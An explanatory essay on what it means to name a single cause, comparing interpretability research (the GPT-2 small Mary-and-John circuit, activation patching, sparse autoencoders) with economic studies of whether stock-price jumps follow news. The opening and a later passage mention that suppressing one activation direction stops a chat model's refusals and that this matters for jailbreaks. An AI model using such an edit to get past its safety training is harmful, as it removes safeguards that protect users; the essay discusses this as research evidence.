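# Single-cause explanations of neural network behaviour when the causes are spread across many parts

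## What does it mean to say that one feature or circuit caused a behaviour?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains the behaviour of neural networks by studying what information their internal parts carry and how those parts together turn an input into an output. Many of its findings are single-cause explanations, which credit a behaviour to one part or one small group of parts. For example, chat models refuse certain requests, and researchers found that they could stop a model from refusing by suppressing a single direction in its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) treats this result as a sign that safety training can leave "a single causal bottleneck" in a model.

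In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that if changing the activations at some layer changes a model's refusals, the experiment shows only that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. It doesn't establish that the experimenters have found the mechanism of refusal, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a refusal). This leaves open what it means to say that a direction in the model's activations caused a refusal, and which experiment would support that claim. Much the same question arises when a journalist blames a fall in the stock market on interest-rate fears.

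### Heads, MLP blocks and features

A standard test case is indirect object identification, in which a model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The right next word is the indirect object, "Mary", since John is the one giving. The task is small enough to study in detail and has one right answer.

A language model of the usual kind, a transformer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position it keeps a long vector of numbers, the residual stream. GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 768 numbers per position and 12 layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds to it:

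$$x_{i+1} = x_i + y_i + y'_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the residual stream at the input to layer $i$, $y_i$ is the summed output of that layer's attention heads, and $y'_i$ is the output of its MLP block.

An attention head moves information between positions. At the final "to", for instance, a head gives each token so far a weight, with the weights adding up to one. It then copies over a transformed version of the information at each position, in proportion to that position's weight. Saying that a head attends to "Mary" means that "Mary" gets most of the weight. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block is a small network that processes each position separately, so it can transform information but not move it. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads.

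After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Researchers usually grade a run by the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A difference of zero means the two names are equally likely. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, measured an average difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 such sentences, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, favour this measure because it is roughly linear in the residual stream, so the total is roughly the sum of the amounts that each part writing to the stream adds or subtracts. It therefore makes sense to ask how much one head contributed. But 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks all contribute to the same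 sum, which is a reason to be wary of single causes from the start.

Heads, MLP blocks and the neurons inside them are components, which are part of the architecture. A model often does not store one concept per component. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and single heads respond to several unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton and co-authors discussed how a network can spread a concept over many units. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if only a few are active at a time. Each concept then has its own direction in the space of activations, rather than its own neuron. Researchers call such a direction a feature.

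To find features they train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a few active features out of a very long list. In the form that *LangFIR* (2026) uses, with the letters changed, it has two steps:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so each entry of $z$ is either zero or a positive strength. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ towards $h$, while a penalty on the size of the entries of $z$ keeps most of them at zero. An experimenter can then steer the model by adding a feature's direction to the residual stream while the model runs, and compare the text with and without the addition, as in *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026).

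Autoencoders reconstruct a model's activations imperfectly. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on GPT-2 small in which replacing the real activations with reconstructions cut performance by 10% when the autoencoder had trained on data from the task itself, and by 40% when it had trained on the full range of text. The word "feature" is also ambiguous. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use it both for the internal direction and for the thing the direction stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. An experiment on the direction shows what it does, but the claim that it stands for bridges, or for refusal, needs separate evidence.

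A circuit, finally, is a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that researchers hold responsible for a task.

### Patching in both directions

The crudest way to find out what a part does is ablation, which means replacing its activation with something uninformative and seeing what the model can no longer do. Zero is the simplest replacement, but it is arbitrary because later parts may depend on the usual value, so many researchers use an average instead. Both methods can remove much more information than the experimenter meant to study, perhaps including the fact that the text is in English.

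Activation patching is more selective because the replacement activation comes from a second prompt that differs in one chosen way. It takes three runs of the model.

1. In the clean run, the experimenter feeds in the sentence about Mary and John, which ends "John gave an apple to", and saves the activations. The model favours "Mary".
2. In the corrupted run, the sentence ends "Mary gave an apple to", so that "John" becomes the right answer. The experimenter saves the activations again.
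3. In the patched run, the experimenter feeds in one of the two prompts once more, but overwrites the activation of one chosen part with the value saved from the other prompt. All later parts recompute as normal.

Heimersheim and Nanda call it noising when a corrupted activation goes into the clean run, and denoising when a clean activation goes into the corrupted run. Noising tests whether the part was necessary to keep the right answer. Denoising tests whether the part is sufficient to bring the right answer back. Write $m$ for the logit difference, and $m(\text{clean};\, A \leftarrow \text{corrupted})$ for the logit difference on the clean prompt when part $A$ takes its corrupted value. The necessity effect $N$ and the sufficiency effect $S$ are then

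$$N(A) = m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{clean};\, A \leftarrow \text{corrupted})$$

$$S(A) = m(\text{corrupted};\, A \leftarrow \text{clean}) - m(\text{corrupted})$$

Both are indirect effects, a term from causal mediation analysis. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) defines an indirect effect as the change in some measure of the output when the experimenter keeps the input fixed and sets one intermediate part to a different value.

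In an invented example, the logit difference is +3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, a gap of 6. Overwriting one head in the clean run with its corrupted value lowers the logit difference from +3 to +1.2, so $N = 1.8$, or 30% of the gap. Overwriting the same head in the corrupted run with its clean value raises the logit difference from −3 to −2.4, so $S = 0.6$, or 10% of the gap. Dividing by the gap puts different tasks on one scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that, for denoising, a normalised value near 1 means that the patch recovers most of the clean behaviour, and a value near 0 means that it does little. It adds that the gap must not be too small.

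$N$ and $S$ can differ. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a toy circuit in which two parts, A and B, feed a third, and the output is either right (1) or wrong (0).

| How A and B combine | Clean run | Clean run with A corrupted | N(A) | Corrupted run | Corrupted run with A clean | S(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed (AND) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either enough (OR) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

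An experimenter who only uses noising would call A indispensable in the AND circuit and irrelevant in the OR circuit, while one who only uses denoising would conclude the reverse. Real transformers can contain both arrangements, for instance a later head that depends on an earlier head's output, or parallel heads that duplicate each other's work.

High scores in both directions can also fail to show how the model does the task. Mueller and colleagues note that if an experimenter replaces a layer's entire output with its output on another prompt, the model gives exactly the answer it would have given to that prompt, because all the information has to pass through that point. $N$ and $S$ then both equal the full gap.

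For a circuit, researchers turn ablation inside out. They ablate everything except the circuit and measure what survives. If $F(M)$ is the average score of the full model and $F(C)$ the average score of the circuit alone, then

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{F(C)}{F(M)}$$

If a model averages 4.0 and a circuit averages 3.0 on its own, the circuit's faithfulness is 75%. This figure depends on which values replace the activations outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, where no name is the right answer, while *Failure by Interference* (2025) uses values from a corrupted run.

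### The 2022 circuit for the Mary and John task

In 2022, Wang and colleagues tried to explain how GPT-2 small completes these sentences. To their knowledge, it was the largest attempt so far to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end, though the model was orders of magnitude smaller than the best ones of the time. Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) revisits it with sparse features to find out what happens inside GPT-2 small on the prompts it gets wrong.

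They worked backwards from the answer. Their tool, path patching, changes what one head sends to one chosen destination while the other heads keep their original values, which separates a head's direct effect from effects that pass through other heads. Patching each head's direct path to the logits singled out a few heads in the last layers. Wang and colleagues then looked for the heads that influenced those heads, and went on in this way until they reached the early layers. They ended with 26 heads in seven groups:

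- Three duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and signal that the name has already occurred.
- Two previous token heads and four induction heads, which form two separate groups, produce the same signal by another route.
- Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the end of the sentence. They pick up the signal and turn attention away from "John".
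- Three name mover heads attend to the name that is left, "Mary", and copy it to the output.
- Two negative name mover heads push the score of the name they attend to down.
- Eight backup name mover heads take over the copying if the name movers are missing.

Separate checks support the labels. On average, the name movers gave the indirect object an attention weight of 0.59. When Wang and colleagues simulated full attention to a name, each name mover put that name among its top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

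They then tested the circuit in three ways. On faithfulness, it scored 87% of the full model's 3.56, a gap of 0.46. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads also did well, with a gap of 0.1, so this test could not show which circuit was more complete.

Completeness is stricter. If one removes the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit and from the full model, the two should suffer alike, so that

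$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

stays small for every choice of $K$ within the circuit. With 26 heads there are 67 million choices. The circuit passed when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole groups. When they searched step by step for the worst case, they found sets for which the two scores differed by up to 3.09, nearly the whole of the original logit difference. Those sets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not say what they had in common. This is the most serious of the three results, because it means that the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

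Minimality guards against padding. Every head $v$ should make a difference in at least one setting, meaning that for some set $K$ the quantity

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is not negligible. With three of the S-inhibition heads already gone, for example, the circuit scored 1.01, and without the remaining one (head 10 of layer 8) it scored 0.24. Every head passed at a threshold of 1% of the full model's score, though for two of the backup heads the change was only from 0.45 to 0.41.

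The circuit also led to a prediction that if the model finds the answer by discarding the name that occurs twice, repeating the other name should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked "John", the wrong answer, above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating "John" once more did not cause a similar increase.

### Five things that "caused" can mean

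A researcher who says that X caused a behaviour may mean that X was necessary for it, sufficient for it, the largest contributor to it, or its only cause, or just that X is a useful place to intervene. Ordinary speech and some philosophy don't distinguish these meanings. On David Lewis's account, which Mueller and colleagues take as their starting point, an effect depends on a cause if the effect would occur if the cause did, and would not occur if the cause did not. Noising and denoising test these two conditions separately, and the Mary and John circuit shows how much the other meanings can differ too.

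Of all the heads that favour the right answer, the three name movers have the strongest direct effect on it, so on one fair reading they make the largest contribution. But they are not necessary. When Wang and colleagues removed all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads compensated.

The S-inhibition heads come closer to controlling the model's choice of name on their own. Wang and colleagues recorded the output of these four heads on sentences in which the subject and the indirect object had traded roles, and patched it into the original sentences. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so patching four heads is enough to make the model prefer the wrong name about as strongly as it had preferred the right one. But in the intact model these heads don't copy a name to the output. They use information from earlier heads to redirect the name movers.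 Patching the duplicate token and induction heads with altered position information produced a drop at least 88% as large as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Two groups on the same chain therefore each seem to account for nearly all of one effect, and their shares add up to well over 100%.

Rankings also depend on the metric. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against all-or-nothing scores such as accuracy, because these can make one contributor among many look like the only one that matters. Suppose that "John" starts 2.5 logits ahead and that three heads each add 1 in favour of "Mary", which leaves "Mary" ahead by 0.5. Measured in logits, the heads contribute equally. But if the experimenter restores them one at a time and records only whether "Mary" is ahead, the first two appear to have no effect and the third appears to account for the whole change.

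A claim that X was the only cause has to rule out every other cause, which none of these experiments does. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks intact when they tested the circuit, so the 87% is the score of 26 heads working with 12 MLP blocks. Removing any single MLP block after the first made little difference, but removing all of the later blocks together took the logit difference to −1.1, so that the model preferred the wrong name. The choice of prompts also hides causes because, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, patching finds only the parts that deal with the difference between the clean and the corrupted prompt. Nanda uses nearly the same pair of sentences in *Attribution Patching* and notes that they reveal nothing about how the model recognises that a name should come next, since a name should come next in both.

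Calling X a useful place to intervene is the weakest claim about how the model works, but it may be enough for an engineer. Mueller and colleagues distinguish explaining a behaviour from locating it for editing. A whole layer is too coarse to explain anything, but an editor can work with one if the edit succeeds and has few side effects. The refusal direction is a useful place to intervene, since suppressing it stops refusals, and Joshi and colleagues cite 2024 work by Arditi and co-authors in which steering causes them. Those results also support the claim that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal on the prompts tested. Neither suppressing the direction nor adding it measures what the rest of the model does when nobody intervenes, so these experiments can't show whether the direction is the only contributor to refusal or the largest of several.

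## Do large price moves usually have a cause that can be named?

Journalists name causes for market moves every day. In *Explained*, Chennamkulath (2026) attributed the worldwide fall in share prices on 7 July 2026 to "a combination of factors rather than a single trigger", including high valuations of AI-related shares, tensions in the Middle East and rising oil prices. In *It's another horrible day in the markets*, Edwards (2026) blamed AI, oil and the French for a bad day that October.

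Financial economists have spent decades checking such explanations. They have minute-by-minute prices and a public archive of news, but they can't replay a trading day without the oil news, as researchers can rerun GPT-2 small with one part changed. They have to judge from when prices moved and by how much.

In the standard theory, a share is worth what investors expect the company to pay out in future, discounted to today's money. The discount rate is the yearly return that investors demand for waiting and taking risks. The price should therefore move only when news changes the expected payments or the discount rate, so researchers can check whether large moves coincide with important news.

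### Economic news and the biggest days

Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1988), in *What Moves Stock Prices?*, tested this on the US market as a whole. They took seven monthly series from 1926 to 1985: dividends, industrial production, the money supply, long-term and short-term interest rates, inflation and the volatility of the stock market (the typical size of its moves in either direction). Investors should react only to surprises, so the three economists forecast each series from past values of all seven and treated the forecast errors as news. Then they fitted

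$$R_t = \alpha + \sum_{i=1}^{7} \beta_i\,u_{i,t} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $R_t$ is the market's return in month $t$, $u_{i,t}$ is the surprise in series $i$, and $\varepsilon_t$ is whatever the surprises leave over. The usual measure of success is $R^2$, the share of the variance in returns that the surprises account for.

Most of the effects had the expected sign. For example, an unexpected rise of 1% in industrial production was associated with a rise of about 0.4% in share prices. But the seven surprises together accounted for only about 19% of the variance, and about 15% in the years from 1946.

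Forecast errors are a crude measure of news, since investors have more information than the seven series contain and may learn in March what the statistics show in May. So Cutler and colleagues also ran regressions that included the series' actual values for the same month and the next two months. This raised the share to between 29% and 39%, depending on how many past months they included. They point out that the true share could be higher, because the regressions leave out changes in expectations about the distant future. It could also be lower, because a falling stock market can itself reduce production, and the regressions would then count an effect of the fall as its cause.

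Wars and elections don't appear in monthly statistics until later, if at all, so Cutler and colleagues looked separately at 49 political, military and policy events between 1941 and 1987. All 49 led the front page of the *New York Times* and were described in its business section as affecting the market, so the selection favoured large reactions. On those days the market moved by 1.46% on average, up or down, compared with 0.56% on all days in the period. It fell 4.37% after Pearl Harbor and 6.62% after President Eisenhower's heart attack, but moved only 0.11% when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The variance of returns on the event days was about 6.4 times that on ordinary days. Since very few days bring news on that scale, the three economists doubted that such events could explain the variation that the monthly statistics had not.

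Cutler and colleagues also took the 50 largest daily moves since 1946 and looked up the reasons that the *New York Times* gave for them. Some were clear, such as the outbreak of the Korean War (a fall of 5.38%) or Truman's surprise election victory (a fall of 4.61%). For the fall of 6.73% on 3 September 1946, the newspaper saw "no basic reason for the assault on prices". For the largest fall, 20.47% on 19 October 1987, it cited worries about the dollar and the trade deficit. The researchers judged that the information in the press was not particularly important on most of the 50 days, and they found nothing more convincing in the papers from the days before and after.

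Bradford Cornell of the California Institute of Technology repeated the exercise for 1988 to 2012 and came to the same view, according to CBS News' *What moves stock prices?* He also found that many of the 50 largest moves came on consecutive days, and that in all but one of those cases the market reversed direction. This is hard to reconcile with the standard theory, because if the first day's news had changed investors' view of the long-run value of American companies, they would be unlikely to change it back a day later.

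Roll (1988), in *R²*, found that company news explained little of the movement in individual stocks' prices. With hindsight, economy-wide influences and the returns of other stocks in the same industry explained, on average, about 35% of the variation in large stocks' monthly returns and 20% of the variation in their daily returns. If company news caused most of the rest, these figures should have risen a good deal when Roll dropped the dates around news reports, because mainly the shared influences would remain, but they changed little. Extreme returns did follow a different pattern without those dates, so company news had some effect, but it was too small to account for most of the unexplained variation.

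### More jumps than news items

A lot can happen in a market in one day, and a newspaper's summary may leave out much of it, so Joulin, Lefevre and colleagues (2008), in *Stock price jumps*, compared one-minute returns with the time stamps on a news wire. Their main source was the Dow Jones feed for 893 US stocks during trading hours from August 2004 to August 2006. They kept the first item of each chain of stories, dropped automated messages and required the company's name in the headline. This left 93,698 items, or about one per stock every five days.

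They called a one-minute return $r(t)$ a jump if

$$|r(t)| > s\,m(t)$$

where $m(t)$ is the average size of the stock's one-minute returns over a two-hour window and $s$ is a threshold. If a stock has been moving by 0.05% a minute, for instance, a move of more than 0.2% counts as a jump at $s = 4$. At that threshold, a smaller set of about 165 stocks with complete data had seven or eight jumps per stock per day, or 177,674 in 149 trading days. The same stocks had 6,443 news items, one every three days for each stock. Even if every item had set off a jump, that would cover less than 4% of the total. And most items set off nothing. In the two minutes after a news item, a jump was only about twice as likely as at any other time.

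The share of jumps that news could explain depends on the threshold. At $s = 8$ there were about a tenth as many jumps, so news could in principle account for a far larger share of them. News also accounts for a growing share as jumps get larger, because the number of jumps above a threshold $s$ falls roughly as $s^{-4}$ overall, but only as $s^{-2.7}$ for jumps that coincide with news. Doubling a high threshold therefore removes about 15 in 16 of all jumps, but only about 5 in 6 of those with news. *The endogenous dynamics of markets* (Bouchaud, 2010) extrapolates the two curves, which cross only at about $s = 60$, far beyond any jump in the data.

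A feed of company news would miss an interest-rate decision that moves every stock at once. To allow for this, Joulin and colleagues generously assumed that economic news was the cause whenever about 10% of the stocks jumped in the same minute. That covered 13% of the individual jumps, and adding jumps shared by a whole industry raised the figure to 21%.

Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2021), in *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes*, repeated the comparison on 300 New York stocks from 2015 to 2019, using Bloomberg news. They grouped jumps that came close together into clusters and excluded any cluster that overlapped with jumps in more than 30 other stocks. They called a cluster news-related if it began between one minute before and four minutes after a burst of news about the company. Of 106,680 clusters, 1,073 (1%) were news-related.

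They also found that volatility behaves differently around the two kinds of jump. It hardly rises on average before a jump with news, but climbs slowly before one without news, and the rise is detectable up to 75 minutes ahead. Afterwards, the extra volatility fades as a power of time, roughly as $t^{-0.68}$ with news and $t^{-0.40}$ without. An hour after the jump, about 6% of the first minute's extra volatility remains if there was news, and about 19% if there was none.

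Marcaccioli and colleagues tested whether single jumps also show the difference by giving a statistical model only the shape of the volatility before and after each of 5,782 larger clusters. Given one cluster with news and one without, the model would correctly pick the one with news 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence of two different processes, but the shapes overlap too much for anyone to identify the cause of a particular jump from its shape.

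### Studies that find more causes

Contrary evidence comes from the largest collection of press explanations so far, *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?* (Baker, Bloom and colleagues, 2021). More than 45 readers coded next-day newspaper articles about big daily moves in national stock markets, assigning each article's explanation to one of 17 categories, including "unknown". A first version covered about 6,200 moves, and the 2025 revision covers 8,049 in 19 countries. For the United States, the threshold is 2.5% in either direction, which gives 1,179 jumps between 1900 and 2023.

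Only 17% of the US jumps had no identifiable reason. In both the United States and Britain, the share of unexplained jumps fell from about 35% to about 10% over the past 90 years. Baker and colleagues attribute the fall to better economic statistics, greater openness by companies and more professional reporting. Policy news, such as central bank decisions and government spending, accounts for over 36% of US jumps, and news about the economy for another 23.5%.

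Baker and colleagues ran several checks on whether journalists were just good at finding stories to fit the jumps. Jumps that newspapers blame on monetary policy occur much more often on the day of a Federal Reserve meeting or the day after, but not after elections or employment reports. When an explanation implies that one industry should react more strongly than the rest, such as banks to news of a bailout, it usually does. On days with a clear explanation, more of the move also falls within a single 15-minute interval, as expected if a particular announcement caused it.

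*What Causes “Jumps” in Stock Prices?* (2025), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, a regional arm of the US central bank, looks for causes without relying on journalists. It counts 638 jumps between 2007 and early 2020 in a fund that follows the Dow Jones index, and matches them to 52 types of economic announcement. Of these jumps, 221 (35%) came within 30 minutes of an announcement of a type matched to at least five jumps. Interest-rate decisions alone account for 140, and 58% of all such decisions came with at least one jump.

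That 58% is hard to explain by coincidence. The period contains about 43,000 half-hours of trading, so a half-hour picked at random has roughly a 1.5% chance of containing one of the 638 jumps. But the list also includes a weekly index of consumer comfort, and jumps followed 12 of its 686 releases, or 1.7%, which is about what chance would produce. So some of the 221 matches probably have nothing to do with the announcement. The St. Louis Fed economists conclude that "many more jumps" have no obvious link to a scheduled announcement or known cause.

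Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues (2012), in *Which News Moves Stock Prices?*, argue that earlier researchers had done a poor job of picking out the news that matters. Their software searched 1.9 million Dow Jones stories about S&P 500 companies from 2000 to 2009 for specific events, such as a merger, a lawsuit or a change in an analyst's rating. It found one in only half of the stories. The variance of a stock's return was 120% higher on days with such an event than on days without news, but only 20% higher on days when the stories contained no recognisable event.

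With this filter, they also found the difference Roll had looked for. The market as a whole explained 33% of the variance in a typical stock's return on days without news, but only 16% on days with an identified event, when the company's own news should be moving the price. Roll had mixed relevant and irrelevant stories, which would have hidden the difference.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies measure such different things that most of their figures could all be right.

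| Study | What moved | Which moves | What counts as a cause | Moves with a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutler and colleagues | US index, daily | 50 largest, 1946–1987 | News important enough to justify the move | A minority |
| Baker and colleagues | US index, daily | 2.5% or more, 1900–2023 | Any reason that a journalist gives | 83% |
| St. Louis Fed | US index fund, within the day | 638 jumps, 2007–2020 | Economic announcement within 30 minutes | 35% |
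| Joulin and colleagues | Single stocks, by the minute | Over 4 times the usual size | Company news on the wire | Under 4%, at one jump per item |
| Marcaccioli and colleagues | Single stocks, by the minute | Clusters of unusually large returns | Company news within minutes | 1% |

Part of the gap comes from different definitions of "jump". An American index moves by more than 2.5% on about one trading day in 29, while a typical stock passes the $s = 4$ threshold several times in a morning, so we shouldn't expect important news behind each of those small moves. Baker and colleagues find that newspapers also explain smaller moves less often. In their data, 9.6% of articles since 1945 give no reason for moves above 2.5%, compared with 17.2% for moves between 2% and 2.5%.

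How much price movement can be traced to news also depends on the time of day. Companies tend to publish important news when the market is closed, so a study of one-minute returns in trading hours leaves out much of the news that moves prices most. In a later paper, *Information, trading, and volatility*, Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues estimate that identifiable news accounts for 49.6% of company-specific volatility overnight but only 12.4% during trading hours. The width of the search window matters too. In *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (2026), which covers 1.68 million news events, most of the price move occurs before and at publication, so a search that begins at the time stamp will miss some real links. A wider window would catch them, but also more coincidences.

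Different studies also leave out different cases. *Interpretable Systematic Risk around the Clock* (2026) uses a language model to sort the news that accompanies market jumps by type. Fewer than 10% of the jumps end up unclassified, but this figure covers only jumps that could be linked to news. The paper describes the evidence on news and jumps in single stocks as mixed.

Cutler and colleagues disagree with Baker and colleagues for a different reason. Both groups use newspapers to study large daily moves in an index, but they differ over how much weight to give a newspaper's explanation. On 3 November 1982 the market rose 3.91%, and the *New York Times* cited relief that the Democrats had made only small gains in the House of Representatives. Under Baker and colleagues' coding rules, a day like this has a named cause. Cutler and colleagues also ask whether such news could make American companies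 worth nearly 4% more, and they doubt it. Baker and colleagues state that they don't address whether the size of a jump reflects the news behind it.

The reason a journalist gives for a price move is some evidence of its cause, and the checks against Federal Reserve meetings show that these reasons are right more often than chance would allow. But the journalist picks the reason after seeing which way the market went. When the S&P 500 rose by about 5% on 26 December 2018, the *New York Times* said strong holiday sales had helped, the *Los Angeles Times* offered three explanations, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that investors were at a loss. Baker and colleagues also checked a small random sample of days without a jump, and found that 57% of the articles still gave a reason for the day's move. Small moves can have small causes, but because journalists often explain them too, their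 explanations of large moves are less informative.

### What could move a price without news

Even on the more generous counts, some large moves have no visible cause. One explanation is that markets amplify small disturbances. On an electronic exchange, the price depends on a short list of standing offers to buy and sell. Joulin and colleagues estimate that the shares on offer at any moment amount to between a hundred-thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the company's total value. Suppose that sellers offer 100 shares at $10.00, 100 at $10.05 and then nothing until $10.40. Someone who wants 250 shares at once will push the price up by 4%. With 1,000 shares on offer at $10.00, the same order would not move the price. The jump requires both the order and the shortage of offers, just as an AND circuit requires both of its inputs.

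Traders who post such offers risk selling just before a rise, so they withdraw them at the first sign of trouble. This thins the list further and makes the next jump more likely. Bouchaud argues that this feedback produces most jumps within the day. In support, Joulin and colleagues show that the largest price changes don't coincide with the largest trades, as they would if huge orders caused the jumps. Marcaccioli and colleagues find that the list of offers thins in the 15 minutes before jumps without news, though the effect is weak.

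They also compare the market with a model that researchers first used for earthquakes and their aftershocks:

$$\lambda(t) = \lambda_0(t) + \sum_{t_i < t} \phi(t - t_i)$$

Here $\lambda(t)$ is the rate of price moves at time $t$, and $\lambda_0(t)$ is the rate at which outside events set them off. Each earlier move, at time $t_i$, raises $\lambda(t)$ by an amount $\phi$ that fades with time. The total area under $\phi$ is $n$, the average number of further moves that one move sets off directly. If $n$ is 0.9, each outside event leads on average to 10 moves in all ($1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots$), and if $n$ is 0.99, to 100. When $n$ is close to 1, a minor event can set off a large burst of moves, and no single trade in the chain accounts for the burst.

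If $\phi$ fades as $1/t^{1+\theta}$ and $n$ is close to 1, the model predicts that volatility will fall as $t^{-(1-\theta)}$ after a shock from outside and as $t^{-(1-2\theta)}$ after a burst from within. Setting $\theta = 0.3$ gives exponents of 0.7 and 0.4, very close to the measured 0.68 and 0.40. This match is the best evidence for feedback. However, the model also predicts that volatility will rise before an internal burst just as it falls afterwards, and in the data the rise is weaker than the fall. Marcaccioli and colleagues suggest that price trends might also feed back on trading, or that some of the jumps they classed as internal were reactions to news missing from their database.

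A second explanation is private information. If a few traders learn something before the public does, their trades will move the price and the newspapers will have nothing to report. Roll thought that the unexplained variation in single stocks came either from this or from "occasional frenzy unrelated to concrete information". *Does Greater Firm-Specific Return Variation Mean More or Less Informed Stock Pricing?* supports the first reading. In companies and industries whose returns are poorly explained by the market's, current returns are more closely related to future earnings, which suggests that traders were acting on real knowledge. Brogaard, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *What Moves Stock Prices?*, use a statistical model to attribute 24% of the variance of stock returns to private information about the company, 37% to public information about it, 8% to information about the whole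 market and 31% to noise.

Bouchaud objects that a trader with valuable private knowledge would buy slowly, in small amounts, to avoid revealing it. This is a good argument against private information as the cause of sudden one-minute jumps, but a much weaker one for the daily and monthly returns that Roll studied, because a slow buyer can still move the price over a week.

The researchers may also have missed the news. Cutler and colleagues concede that nobody can refute this, but argue that anything important enough to move the whole market would almost surely leave traces in official statistics or the press. Their argument is more convincing for an index than for a single company, where the news may be a remark to analysts. *Riding Wavelets* (2024), a follow-up to the work on the 300 stocks, warns that gaps in the news data can lead researchers to wrongly label a jump as unrelated to news.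 It also mentions a minute on 24 September 2019 in which 248 stocks jumped together, and a feed organised by company could easily contain no matching item for such a jump. Boudoukh and his co-authors showed that better searches find more news, but even with their better filter, news accounted for only about an eighth of company-specific volatility in trading hours. When Joulin and colleagues added Reuters stories to their Dow Jones feed, the number of news items grew by 26% and their conclusions stayed the same.

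Under all three explanations, a search for news will sometimes find nothing, so finding nothing doesn't favour any of them or show that a move had many causes. A trader with private information is a single cause, and so is a headline missing from the database. Only feedback in a thin market is a distributed cause, and the evidence for it comes from the build-up before jumps and the slow decay after them.

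To show that many causes combined, one has to identify them and explain how they combined. The St. Louis Fed economists try to do this for the second half of 2019, when the index fund they studied had an unusual number of jumps. They point to "a confluence of individually unremarkable events": changes in the Federal Reserve's balance sheet, corporate tax payments, new government borrowing and bank regulation. Together these drained cash from the short-term lending markets, and the strain then "likely" spread to shares. This last step is a conjecture that other researchers can test.

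## Why can testing parts one at a time name the wrong cause?

Interpretability researchers can look for the cause of a model's behaviour by ablating each part in turn and seeing which removal weakens the behaviour most. A part that contributes little can rank first in this test, because the effect of ablating one part depends on what the other parts are doing.

### Two parts and a score of 10

Suppose that a model scores 10 on some behaviour, and that ablating two parts, A and B, together brings the score down to 0. Write $L(A)$ for the loss from ablating A alone and $L(A,B)$ for the loss from ablating both. The interaction between A and B is the amount by which the joint loss differs from the sum of the separate losses:

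$$I(A,B) = L(A,B) - L(A) - L(B)$$

| How A and B combine | Loss without A | Loss without B | Sum | Loss without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| Both are necessary (AND) | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | −10 |
| They add | 6 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In the OR case, the behaviour is overdetermined, meaning that either part alone is enough to produce it, so testing the parts separately misses both. In the AND case, the behaviour needs both parts, so removing either one loses the full score of 10, and the separate losses add up to 20. If the parts' effects simply add, separate tests give the right answer.

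Suppose three parts of a network, A, B and C, produce a behaviour that scores 10 points. A and B can each supply the same 8 points alone, and C independently supplies the other 2. Ablating only A or only B leaves the score unchanged, because the other still supplies the 8 points. Ablating C lowers the score by 2. Testing one part at a time therefore ranks C first, although C accounts for only a fifth of the behaviour.

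Testing pairs would solve this case, but not one in which any of three parts is enough on its own, because ablating two of them would still leave the behaviour intact. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ sets of all sizes, so nobody can test every combination. Even complete results would have to be combined with a rule for dividing the effects of interactions among the parts, such as Shapley values from game theory.

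### Two rocks and one bottle

Philosophers have long argued about such cases. In an example from Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment, and either alone would have shattered the bottle, the breakage is overdetermined. In a case of preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but the bottle would have broken without her throw because Billy's rock would have hit it a moment later.

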